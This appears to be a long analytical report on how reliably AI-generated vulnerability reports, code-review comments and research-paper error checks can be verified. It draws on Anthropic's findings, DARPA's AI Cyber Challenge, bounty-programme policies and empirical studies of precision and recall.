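The 1,752 findings from May are the clearest evidence of what a check can achieve, because the same claims can be compared before and after it. Without the check, maintainers would have received all 1,752 as reports of high or critical vulnerabilities. Reviewers judged 9% false and another 28% overrated, so Anthropic could hold back the false reports and correct the overstated ratings.

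The review helped mostly by correcting severity ratings. A project that only wants to know whether a bug exists would have gained relatively little from it, since about nine in ten findings were real anyway. But a project that handles serious vulnerabilities in private and under time pressure can lose nearly as much time to an overrated bug as to a false one. The review probably missed some overrated bugs, given how many ratings maintainers lowered.

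Reports that skipped the firms also appear to have included many duplicates. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted to receive everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The dashboard for 2 November shows 3,225 reports sent without review. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting some withdrawn findings and the many reported findings that turned out to duplicate its others. If the two totals cover the same kind of report, about a third of the unverified reports were duplicates or later withdrawn. Comparing new findings with earlier ones before sending them might have spared maintainers much of the work of handling these reports, and would not have required reproducing any bugs.

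Checking also delays reports, and even a report that the firms have correctly confirmed is useless to maintainers if they have already fixed the bug. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace up to then. In September he counted 18 findings on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Mozilla avoided the delay by accepting unchecked findings, which made sense because it could verify a crash quickly and had engineers available to fix the bugs. If a small volunteer project accepted unchecked findings that were slower to test or had less conclusive tests, it might not have time for the work.

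Anthropic knows which reports a firm checked, so it could measure the effect on maintainers more directly by publishing how often they accepted checked and unchecked reports. Projects that ask for unchecked findings may be better staffed or more tolerant of errors than others, but comparing the two kinds of report within the same project would account for most of these differences.

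## Programmes that demand a working demonstration

Some programmes go further than Mozilla and count a claim only if it comes with a working demonstration. The strictest example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest and announced the winners in August 2025. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final.

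### How the contest judged a claim

For the final, the organisers chose 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, including curl, and planted 63 vulnerabilities in them. They wrote most of these themselves, basing them on historical flaws, so that the vulnerabilities could not have been in the AI models' training data. Each project came with at least one fuzzing harness.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as "one which enables a harness-reachable crash". To claim one, a system had to submit the crashing input as raw bytes and name the harness and build settings, including any sanitiser. The submission had no field for an explanation, so good writing could not help a system's claim.

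The organisers' software then fed the input to the harness to check whether the crash recurred reliably. It ran each input 100 times by default, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final whose authors include organisers and contestants. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run. Systems that tried their inputs just once discarded valid demonstrations, and a triager who gives up after one failed attempt can make the same mistake.

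A crash earned no points if the bug was in the harness rather than the project's code. A working demonstration earned up to two points and a patch up to six, and both lost up to half their value as the deadline approached.

Wrong submissions lowered the score. For each challenge, the organisers calculated *r*, the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. They left out submissions that counted as neither, such as a second input that triggered the same flaw. They then multiplied the team's points by

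1 − (1 − *r*)⁴.

Two hypothetical teams each earn 20 points on a challenge from nine accurate submissions. The first team also made one inaccurate submission, so *r* is 9/10 and the multiplier is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, which leaves it with practically all its points. The second team made 36 inaccurate submissions, so *r* is 9/45, or 0.2. Its multiplier is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904, which leaves it with 11.8 points.

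This penalty is mild until a team is wrong most of the time. A team that is wrong half the time loses only 6%. If the first invented team sent one more input, it would lose about 0.02 points if the input failed and earn at least a point if it worked, so even a guess with a 2% chance of success would be worth sending. The rerun therefore probably deterred false claims more than the penalty did, because a guess earned nothing unless it crashed the program. The teams also had the organisers' tools for running a harness, so they could check in advance whether an input would cause a crash.

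### What the finalists found

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The announcement gives the patched share as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. No single team came close to the combined total. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, reported finding 28 vulnerabilities and applying 19 patches.

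The 86% is the share of the flaws that the systems found, and doesn't measure how often their claims were right. It also isn't all due to AI. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws under ideal conditions, it found 34 of them. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer had missed, mostly in challenges that pointed them to a recent change in the code.

The company Theori finished third, but would have beaten Trail of Bits to second place without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. The penalty seems to have come mainly from its patches, only 31.7% of which counted as accurate. Some of the others were probably repeats, since the organisers credited the smallest set of patches that fixed everything and counted the rest as inaccurate.

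The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. DARPA's total can't reflect the maintainers' verdicts, because the organisers were still disclosing the flaws to the projects when it was announced. Ten of the 25 were in C code, and four of those were signed integer overflows, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space set aside for it. Most of the 15 in Java made a program run out of memory or stack space. The maintainers of libvpx rejected a report of that kind, so other projects might not accept some of the 25 as valid.

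In one part of the final, which resembled ordinary triage, the organisers sent the systems 13 written reports, eight correct and five incorrect, and asked them to judge whether each was correct. Two teams that let a language model judge the reports got ten and nine right, while calling every report correct would have got eight. Three other teams relied mainly on crashes they had already produced, and endorsed a report if it matched one. Two of these made no mistakes but judged only eight reports between them. The third, the overall winner Team Atlanta, judged eight and endorsed two false ones because it had wrongly matched them to real crashes.

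Demonstrations were even weaker evidence that a fix was correct. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked it to write patches. For 53 of the flaws, it wrote a patch that built, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Two reviewers read these patches and rejected 20 of them (38%). Some of the rejected patches put a fixed limit on a loop without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Another made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

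### Chrome's guide and GitHub's rule

Programmes that receive reports from the public can't automate the check so easily, because each report may concern a different part of the software and need its own test. Chromium's guide to AI-written reports therefore puts the cheapest checks first:

1. Skip the prose and look for the code.
2. Check that any outside references exist and are relevant.
3. Read the proof of concept, without running it yet, to see whether it could work.
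4. Look up the functions in any stack trace to see whether the order of calls is plausible.

Triagers can close a report straight away if it has neither a simple, plausible proof of concept nor a trace that looks valid.

Besides invented function names and missing code, the guide lists many signs that an AI wrote a report. The report may cite an unrelated CVE entry or a nonexistent section of a technical standard. Its proof of concept may be far too complicated, or the report may claim a crash without including a trace. The guide also lists heavy use of emojis, references to much older versions of Chrome, explanations of steps that any human researcher would take for granted, and dozens of reports a day from one person.

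Some of these signs are much better reasons for doubt than others. Citing a section that doesn't exist is an error, and suggests that the reporter checked little else. Emojis suggest only that an AI wrote the text, and Liu and colleagues found no clear link between AI authorship and validity. Chromium warns that no single sign is proof and that AI use doesn't make a report invalid, but it still lets triagers give AI reports lower priority. Lowering their priority made more sense when AI use was unusual. The guide gives no figures on how many reports triagers close at each step or how many of those later turn out to be valid.

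GitHub made a working proof of concept compulsory for bug reports in May 2026. It must show that an attacker could exploit the flaw and what harm would follow, according to Help Net Security. GitHub also expects people to validate AI-assisted findings before they send them. It will close reports of anything on its published list of ineligible findings, and this may lower the reporter's Signal, HackerOne's measure of how well a person's past reports have turned out.

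GitHub does not appear to have published acceptance rates from before or after the change. A higher rate alone wouldn't show that the rule was working, because turning away every report without a demonstration could raise the rate while missing real vulnerabilities. GitHub would also need to publish how many vulnerabilities it confirmed.

### The pauses at HackerOne and Google

Other programmes have stopped taking reports, though not always because the reports were false. HackerOne runs the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that has paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012 for finding flaws in open-source software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne paused submissions in 2026, saying that AI was helping people find flaws faster and that the balance between finding and fixing them had to change.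 Until then, 80% of the money had gone to discoveries and 20% to supporting fixes.

If that explanation is complete, a demonstration requirement would have helped little, because someone still has to fix a proven flaw. But HackerOne gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether AI-generated reports had played a part, according to a report reposted by Blizine (2026). In *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the JavaScript platform Node.js gave another reason for pausing its own bounty.

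On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through the reward programme for its open-source software. Like curl when it ended its bounty, Google cited a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*. Google had already warned in March about invented bugs and trivial findings (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

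The pause is narrower than some headlines suggest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*, Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, meaning the tools and outside components that go into its products. It may also accept reports of some product flaws through its cloud programme, and it has encouraged people to send patches to a separate reward scheme.

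"The vast majority" refers to a share of automated submissions. Google hasn't disclosed the rate, how it recognises automation, or how many of the invalid reports included a reproducer. It is therefore unclear from the pause whether a stricter demand for demonstrations would have solved the problem.

Submissions to the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

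### When the reproducer runs but the report is wrong

In Liu and colleagues' study, maintainers rejected nearly a quarter of the reproducers labelled as AI-generated. Some reproducers don't run, which a reviewer will discover quickly. Problems are harder to spot in those that run as promised. The table lists four common problems in a suggested order for checking. Before any of these checks, the reviewer should read the program and then run it only on an isolated machine, since a stranger wrote it.

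| Possible problem | Check first | Then | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test uses the software in a way its documentation rules out | Compare each call with the documentation | Correct the call and rerun the test | Ask whether any real program would make the original call |
| The test runs on a modified copy | Get the exact version and a list of all changes, including settings | Rerun the test on a clean official copy | Ask whether an attacker could make the changes |
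| The failure appears only under a sanitiser | Read which kind of error the sanitiser reports | Rerun the test on a normal build | Read the code to see what harm the error could do |
| The test shows a crash, but the report claims far more | Write down what happened when the test ran | Compare that with each claim in the report | Accept what the test shows and ask for evidence of the rest |

Suppose a function's documentation requires a block of at least 64 bytes, and a reproducer passes the function a block of 16. The function writes past the end of the block and the sanitiser correctly reports a memory error, but the mistake is in the reproducer. With a block of the right size the error disappears, and the maintainer can close the report by quoting the documentation. If the documentation didn't mention a minimum size, the reporter would at least have found a gap in it.

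One of Chromium's warning signs is a version of the second problem, in which a proof of concept patches the browser to directly call functions an attacker can't normally reach. A test that modifies the browser can still qualify, as Mozilla's approach to Firefox's sandbox shows.

With the third problem, rerunning the test without the sanitiser can easily mislead the reviewer. A program may read memory it shouldn't and carry on normally, so a normal-looking run doesn't disprove a memory error. The type of error matters more. A write past the end of a block can do serious damage even if it is harmless on the reviewer's machine. A signed integer overflow may only produce a wrong number that the program never uses, but C doesn't guarantee even that, so someone has to trace where the number goes.

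A reviewer can also miss a real error by using the wrong sanitiser. One of the contest's planted flaws, in a video decoder, was a signed integer overflow, which AddressSanitizer doesn't detect. Only Trail of Bits' system handled it.

The fourth problem mostly concerns severity. If a report claims that an attacker can run code but its reproducer only makes the program stop, the maintainer can confirm the bug and leave the larger claim open. Programmes set their own policies on how much more evidence to demand. Mozilla doesn't ask for a demonstrated attack, while GitHub wants to see the impact. The contest's organisers avoided the issue by awarding the same points for any qualifying crash, however dangerous.

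### What the requirement costs

Requiring a demonstration moves work from the reviewer to the reporter. This seems fair when the reporter has an AI tool that can write and run a test in minutes. It is much harder on someone whose server crashed once, under heavy load, with private data in memory. That person may have evidence of a serious flaw but no way to reproduce it.

Experienced researchers also complain about delays. Shubham Shah, who co-founded the security company Assetnote, said that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports, and that he couldn't see himself continuing to send high-quality research to programmes that treat him like someone with no track record. He objects more to the flood of bad reports than to demonstrations. A rule that screened out unproven reports early might even help him, if triagers looked at his proof sooner.

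Some real flaws are hard to demonstrate even for a well-funded system. The finalists had up to $85,000 each for computing and $50,000 for language models, yet there were nine planted flaws that none of them could demonstrate. Two of the hardest were in curl and required inputs that had gone through cryptographic calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong. One flaw in the PDF library PDFBox made the program hang so often that testing could not reach others.

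The contest also showed that a system can fix a flaw it has never triggered. In a network tool called Shadowsocks, the organisers had planted the same mistake at five places in one large function. Zhang and colleagues report that three systems recognised the pattern and patched places where they had not produced a crash. DARPA let a patch score without a demonstration from the same team. A live programme could make a similar exception for mistakes that are plain from the code, like the reversed check in OpenSSL.

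Mikaël Barbero of the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, thinks programmes should ask for something else as well. In Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!*, he argues that the central piece of evidence in an AI-discovered report is now the prompt, the instructions that someone gave the AI. The finished report is only the AI's summary, and it may leave out failed attempts and present guesses as facts. Barbero still considers steps to reproduce useful, but no longer sufficient. He would also ask for:

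- the model's name and version;
- the code it examined, including the exact version;
- the tools it could use;
- the number of runs and retries;
- whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning.

The best argument for his proposal is the number of attempts an agent can make. Suppose an automatic check wrongly approves 1% of false findings. If an agent produces ten false findings, the check will probably stop them all. If it produces 1,000, about ten will get through, each with a report that it passed. A maintainer who sees only one of those reports cannot tell how many candidates the agent tried.

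The prompt may also explain mistakes that a reproducer can't reveal. If nobody told the agent what a project counts as a vulnerability, its severity ratings deserve little trust, as OSS Scanner's results on curl suggest. But the prompt is poor evidence about whether the failure is real. Kroah-Hartman used a crude prompt and still judged most of the resulting patches right. Even a careful prompt can produce a false finding, and the same prompt may give a different answer on another run.

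Barbero offers no data on whether reports with prompts prove true more often. Maintainers would also have to take the prompt and the number of attempts on trust, because a reporter could tidy up the prompt and understate the attempts. But they can check the exact version of the code themselves and rerun a reproducer on it.

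## Audits of AI code review comments

Review comments seldom come with the evidence that bug bounty programmes demand. Usually the code's author reads the comment and either changes the code or leaves it alone, and normally nobody records whether the comment was correct. Researchers have to infer that from what the author did next, or check each comment themselves.

### How an AI reviewer comments on a change

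On GitHub, developers propose changes as pull requests, which show the lines that a change adds and removes. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, describe how ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most popular of the 16 AI reviewers they studied, handles one:

1. A developer opens a pull request or adds to it, which starts the tool.
2. The tool compares the new version of the code with the old one.
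3. It sends the changes to a language model, one file at a time, with an instruction to look for problems.
4. It posts the model's answer as a comment next to the changed lines.

The model receives only the changes, so it can't detect, for example, that a function in another file has already checked the input. Some newer tools supply more context. CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, copies the whole repository, maps how its parts depend on one another and runs conventional checking programs before it comments.

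Review comments are much shorter than bug reports. The comments in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 790 characters, less than a third of the median for bug reports with AI involvement in Liu and colleagues' study. A comment typically makes one claim about one passage and may propose replacement code, but it seldom includes a reproducer. A false comment may waste only a few minutes of the code author's time, but if the author believes it, the mistake can enter the code before release.

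### Three measures of a comment's success

Studies of review comments use three measures, which can give very different results for the same comment:

- the author changed the code afterwards;
- the author marked the comment as useful or resolved, or accepted it in a reply;
- an independent checker compared the comment with the code and found it true.

A false comment can count as a success on the first measure. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a comment that CodeRabbit labelled "Critical". It warned that a program would request pages of results in an endless loop, and recommended extra checks. The developer replied that the server determines whether another page exists, and that the program requests one only if the server indicates that it does. By this account, the loop could not happen.

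If the developer had been in a hurry and added the checks anyway, the code would have changed as the comment proposed, and a study using the first measure would have counted the comment as a success. If the developer had also marked the conversation as resolved, the comment would have passed the second measure too. Only someone who traced what the server sends would have found that the claim was false.

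It is also common for a correct comment to lead to no change. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit pointed out that a function did not handle errors. The developer agreed but left the code as it was, because he or she did not want error handling while the program was a prototype.

### What developers did with the comments

Three field studies show how much the choice of measure matters.

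| Study | Comments | Tools | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4,486 by AI and 1,166 by people, in 51 repositories | Four AI reviewers that run through GitHub Actions | Later changes to the file carried out at least one suggestion | 0.9% to 19.2% for AI, 60.0% for people |
| Lin and colleagues | 31,073 that drew a reply, in 239 repositories | CodeRabbit | The reply accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
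| Cynthia and colleagues | 54,713 in 341 repositories | GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex | Someone marked the conversation as resolved | 72.9%, 67.2% and 54.8% |

Sun and colleagues used one language model to decide whether a comment contained a specific suggestion, and another to decide whether the author had carried it out. The models agreed with human labels on whether the author had acted for about 91.5% of 150 comments. For 80% of the AI comments, this was easy to judge because the file did not change between the comment and the merge (when the project adopts the change).

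Differences in accuracy explain only part of the large gap between AI and human comments. A human reviewer may have to approve the change, so the code's author has a reason to act even on a comment that seems wrong. The AI reviewers in this study also used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. A newer comparison, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), still found that projects adopted a significantly lower share of the code suggested by AI agents (16.6%) than of the code suggested by human reviewers.

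The CodeRabbit study covers only the 9% of comments that drew a reply, so it leaves out developers who fixed a problem or ignored a comment without replying. Lin and colleagues sorted 297 of the replies by hand and used GPT-5.1, which agreed well with their labels, to sort the rest. They told the model to treat a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement or called in another person, so it probably counted some noncommittal replies as rejections.

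Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, but not always because the comments were wrong. In 42.0% of rejections, the comment was valid but the developer had deliberately chosen a simpler solution or preferred another style. In 43.3%, the developer said that the problem did not exist. These 7,570 comments make up 24% of those with a reply. The remaining 76% may also include false comments, because nobody checked the ones that developers accepted.

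The share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers judged 35.8% of comments about functional defects invalid, compared with 25.1% of comments about maintainability. This may be partly because a claim that code will fail is easier to disprove than a claim that it could be tidier.

The resolved mark used by Cynthia and colleagues gives the most favorable rates but is the weakest evidence that a comment is correct. An author can close a conversation because the comment led to a fix, or just to clear it away. The mark also misses comments that developers accepted. The researchers read 470 unresolved conversations in which a developer had replied, and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them. In 63 others, the developer said that the comment was factually wrong, and in four the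 AI had invented something. In one of those four, the AI warned that a change had removed Java setup steps that had never existed.

The strongest predictor of whether a developer resolved or otherwise acted on a comment was whether it included replacement code, which GitHub lets an author apply directly. This suggests that the rate at which developers act on comments depends on convenience as well as accuracy. The paper gives contradictory dates for its pull requests, so it is unclear which versions of the tools wrote the comments.

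Some researchers look at what happened to the whole pull request. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45.20% of pull requests reviewed only by AI agents and 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. Merge rates are even weaker evidence about the comments, because projects may leave unwanted or abandoned changes for the agents to review.

### Were the comments true?

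Few studies have independently checked whether AI review comments are correct, and those studies are small. The most useful is *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which examined 92 comments that four AI reviewers had made on six pull requests. Two people examined each comment with access to the full repository and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 77 of the comments (84%) useful, meaning they identified a valid problem or suggested an improvement.

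With 92 comments, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 90%, and the uncertainty is greater than that range implies because the comments come from only six pull requests. A comment can also count as "useful" without identifying a bug. Still, the result suggests that most comments from recent tools are at least defensible, even though authors act on far fewer of them.

Human reviewers also make false comments. *CRJudgeBench* (2026), by Pan, Li and colleagues, examined human-written comments from ten popular Python projects and found that 65 of the 829 that could be assessed (7.8%) were technically wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that projects write for AI agents and confirmed that 25 of 1,987 comments (1.3%) were false. These rates come from different projects and kinds of comment than the 84%, so they allow only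 a rough comparison between AI and human reviewers.

Checking the comments with a language model would be much cheaper, but Pan and colleagues' results are discouraging. They gave models access to the repository and a mixture of true and false comments. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, recognised 98.69% of the true comments but only 20.77% of the false ones. Sentinel, a model they had trained for the task, caught 37.69% of the false ones.

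Errors of this size can make a poor reviewer look excellent. Suppose that 60 of every 100 comments are true. A judge with GLM-5.3's error rates would approve 59 of those and 32 of the 40 false ones, so the reviewer's measured precision would be 91% instead of 60%. Most of the false comments in the test were true human comments that the researchers had altered by reversing a statement, naming a different function or moving the comment to another file. AI reviewers' own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot, so the actual overestimate could be smaller or larger than in this example.

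It seems more feasible to check only whether a comment has any basis in the code under review. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a method for doing this, tested on projects at the software company Atlassian. The method achieved an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would mean that it caught every baseless comment without a false alarm, but its verdicts matched developers' preferences only 67% of the time. A comment that passes this check can still be wrong about what the code does.

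### Benchmarks with known defects

Researchers use changes with known bugs to measure *recall*, the share of those bugs that a reviewer finds, because field studies can't show what the reviewer missed.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs that Python projects had fixed to the pull requests that introduced them. They gave 174 of these pull requests to AI reviewers. Three language models then judged whether any comment identified the known bug and whether each of the other comments made a valid suggestion.

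The best systems, based on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found about a third of all the bugs, and 48.8% and 45.8% of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of all the bugs, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at the quality of its comments could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

None of these systems uses the newest models, so current recall may be higher. The 78.0% figure also depends on the judges. Three developers labelled 60 comments from another of the reviewers, and one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the developers' majority label on 71.7% of them. The developers did not agree well with one another either, which suggests that usefulness is partly subjective.

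### True comments that the answer key leaves out

Precision is harder to measure with a benchmark because the answer key lists only the problems that somebody has already found. If a pull request contains a bug that is missing from the key, a reviewer who reports it is right, but a scorer who relies on the key will mark the comment as false.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' benchmark, c-CRAB, shows how large this error can be. They took 234 comments that people made on 184 pull requests and turned each into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. A coding agent then revises the code using only the AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer gets credit for each test that now passes. Codex got credit for 20.1% of the tests and Claude Code for 32.1%, with the open-source PR-Agent and the commercial Devin in between.

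The four AI reviewers made 3,528 comments and passed 234 tests, counting a test once for each reviewer that passed it. If each pass came from one comment and all the other comments were false, precision would be about 7%. But people who read a sample of the comments judged 84% of them useful. Most comments missing from the answer key were probably valid concerns that the human reviewers had not raised.

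The tests can also reject a comment that found the right problem. In one case, a human reviewer objected that a database field was too short and asked for a type without a length limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it. The test checked the source code for the human reviewer's solution, so Claude Code got no credit.

To correct for incomplete keys, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues use the key only to measure recall and judge other comments by hand. Pereira and colleagues also correct for this by counting valid comments outside the key in a separate usefulness rate, which is subject to the errors of the model that judges them. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* removes the 25 false comments from the key before testing any AI reviewer. Two people then decide whether an AI review covers each remaining concern, and must quote the passage that does. These steps make the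 paper's recall figures more trustworthy, but they don't show whether the AI's additional comments are true.

Another approach is to ask the model for a verdict on the whole change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three current Claude models accept or reject 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a further check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the repository and run their own tests. The table shows their results at high effort, a setting that makes a model do more work before answering. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

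| Model | Wrong patches rejected (recall) | Correct patches rejected | Precision of rejections | Precision if one patch in six were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 of 55 (55%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 90% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 87% | 46% |

The sample contains far more wrong patches than a project would normally receive, which makes the rejections look more reliable. The stricter tests reject roughly one in six such Django patches. At that rate, a third of Opus's rejections would be mistaken, because it would see many more correct patches that it could reject by accident. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 2% to 19%, so the share of rejections that are correct could be anywhere from about 87% down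 to 37%.

The recall figures may understate the reviewers' performance. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test checks something that the original request may not have asked for, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check every change before developers submit it. The company therefore has an interest in the subject, but the results are unfavorable to AI review. They conclude that none of the settings makes a strong gate, since each accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

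### Catching more bugs and inventing more

A reviewer can raise its recall by making more claims. OpenAI studied the drawbacks of doing so in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Its researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and rated whether each had caught the inserted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

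CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. But both models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

The researchers found a way to adjust this balance. For each piece of code, their system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

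quality score + λ × number of passages criticised.

The quality score came from a second model, trained to predict the contractors' ratings. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training later models.

In "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs," some contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. These teams of contractor and model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, though still more than contractors working without it. At the same level of thoroughness, the teams made fewer false claims than the model could by adjusting λ, the setting that trades thoroughness against false claims.

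OpenAI tested its own model with its own contractors, and the programs were short. Later work suggests that the trade-off exists but shows that it isn't fixed. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, having a model criticise and revise its own review improved both recall and usefulness for all four models tested. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, raising Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches with no additional false alarms. The same change for Haiku caught eight more but added five false alarms.

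*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often conclude that correct code fails to meet its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. The models in Shen and colleagues' study rejected relatively few correct patches, perhaps because they could run the code.

The advantage of combining people with a critic depends on people deleting the false comments. OpenAI's contractors, whose job was to assess the code, typically spent around fifty minutes on each example. Developers who receive several comments on every pull request are unlikely to spend that long, so they may miss more of the false ones.

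## Errors that AI reviewers report in research papers

AI systems now report errors in research papers on a large scale. Some check published papers, and others take part in peer review for conferences and journals. A reviewer can often test a claim about code by running the code, but someone who knows the subject has to read the passage to judge most claims about a proof, a definition or a choice of method.

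### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's model GPT-5 to examine 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the leading AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The model first listed errors in each paper. A second pass removed those it judged to be false and marked the rest as "substantive" if they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The researchers wanted only objective errors, those with a clear right or wrong answer, such as wrong calculations, incorrect formulas and contradictions. They told the model to ignore novelty, writing quality and the design of experiments.

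The checker reported an average of 4.66 errors per paper and at least one in all but 19 papers. It classified 54.0% of them as errors in mathematics or formulas, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables or figures, and 5.3% in cross-references.

To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 errors that the checker had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Allowing for chance alone, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 87%. The researchers drew the sample only from the roughly 27% of papers with at least one supposedly substantive error, so precision in the other papers could be higher or lower.

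The people who wrote the study also confirmed the errors, and they don't say how often two of them agreed that an error was real, but they publish examples in enough detail for readers to check. They judged 86 of the 316 reported errors, about 27%, to be both real and substantive. The share is probably lower in papers outside the sample.

The study's best-known result, a rise from 3.8 to 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS paper between 2021 and 2025, is based on reported errors that nobody had confirmed. If 83.2% of the reports across the whole collection were real, the overall average would fall from 4.66 to about 3.9 mistakes per paper.

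Many false reports came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root from a correct formula, and the checker reported the result as a mistake, although the root was visible in the original PDF. Other false reports came from unusual notation.

To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them on average, with the best result for mathematics (66.7%) and the worst for cross-references (53.8%). An author who receives a clean report therefore can't assume the paper is free of errors.

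The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed errors, and the researchers judged 157 of the fixes correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes and 65% of the confirmed errors, though the paper's summary incorrectly gives 75.8% as the share of identified mistakes.

### What can replace a rerun

One confirmed error comes from the appendix of a 2021 ICLR paper on federated learning, a way to train one model on data held by many devices. The paper defines a loss, a number that training tries to reduce, as

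ℓ = log(1 + e^(−μ)),

and gives its derivative, the rate at which ℓ changes with μ, as −μ / (1 + e^μ). The checker reported that the numerator should be −1. A reader can settle this by redoing the derivation:

1. The derivative of log(u) is the derivative of u divided by u.
2. Here u is 1 + e^(−μ), and its derivative is −e^(−μ).
3. The derivative of ℓ is therefore −e^(−μ) / (1 + e^(−μ)).
4. Multiplying the top and bottom by e^μ gives −1 / (1 + e^μ).

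The checker was right, as a numerical test also shows. The loss is 0.69315 at μ = 0 and 0.68816 at μ = 0.01, so its slope near μ = 0 is about −0.5. The corrected formula gives −0.5 at μ = 0, while the published one gives zero. A test at μ = 1 would miss the error, because both formulas give the same answer there.

This shows that the printed formula is wrong, but the experiments may still be correct. Machine-learning software normally calculates derivatives automatically, so the mistake may exist only in the appendix. Someone would have to read the code to find out.

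A theorem can be true even if its published proof is faulty, so when a checker finds an error in a proof, the theorem needs to be checked too. In another ICLR paper, the checker found an unjustified step in a proof that a neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs (sets of points and links). The human reviewer then looked for a counterexample and found one using two graphs, each with two unconnected points. The points had the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second. If the network swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and then pools the old and new numbers, both graphs yield 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the theorem was false.

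A reader can recompute a table's totals and averages from its entries and compare them with the text. In one paper, the text reported 500 steps of an optimisation method, but the table listed 1,000. The two numbers can't both be right, though only the authors' code or records could show which is wrong.

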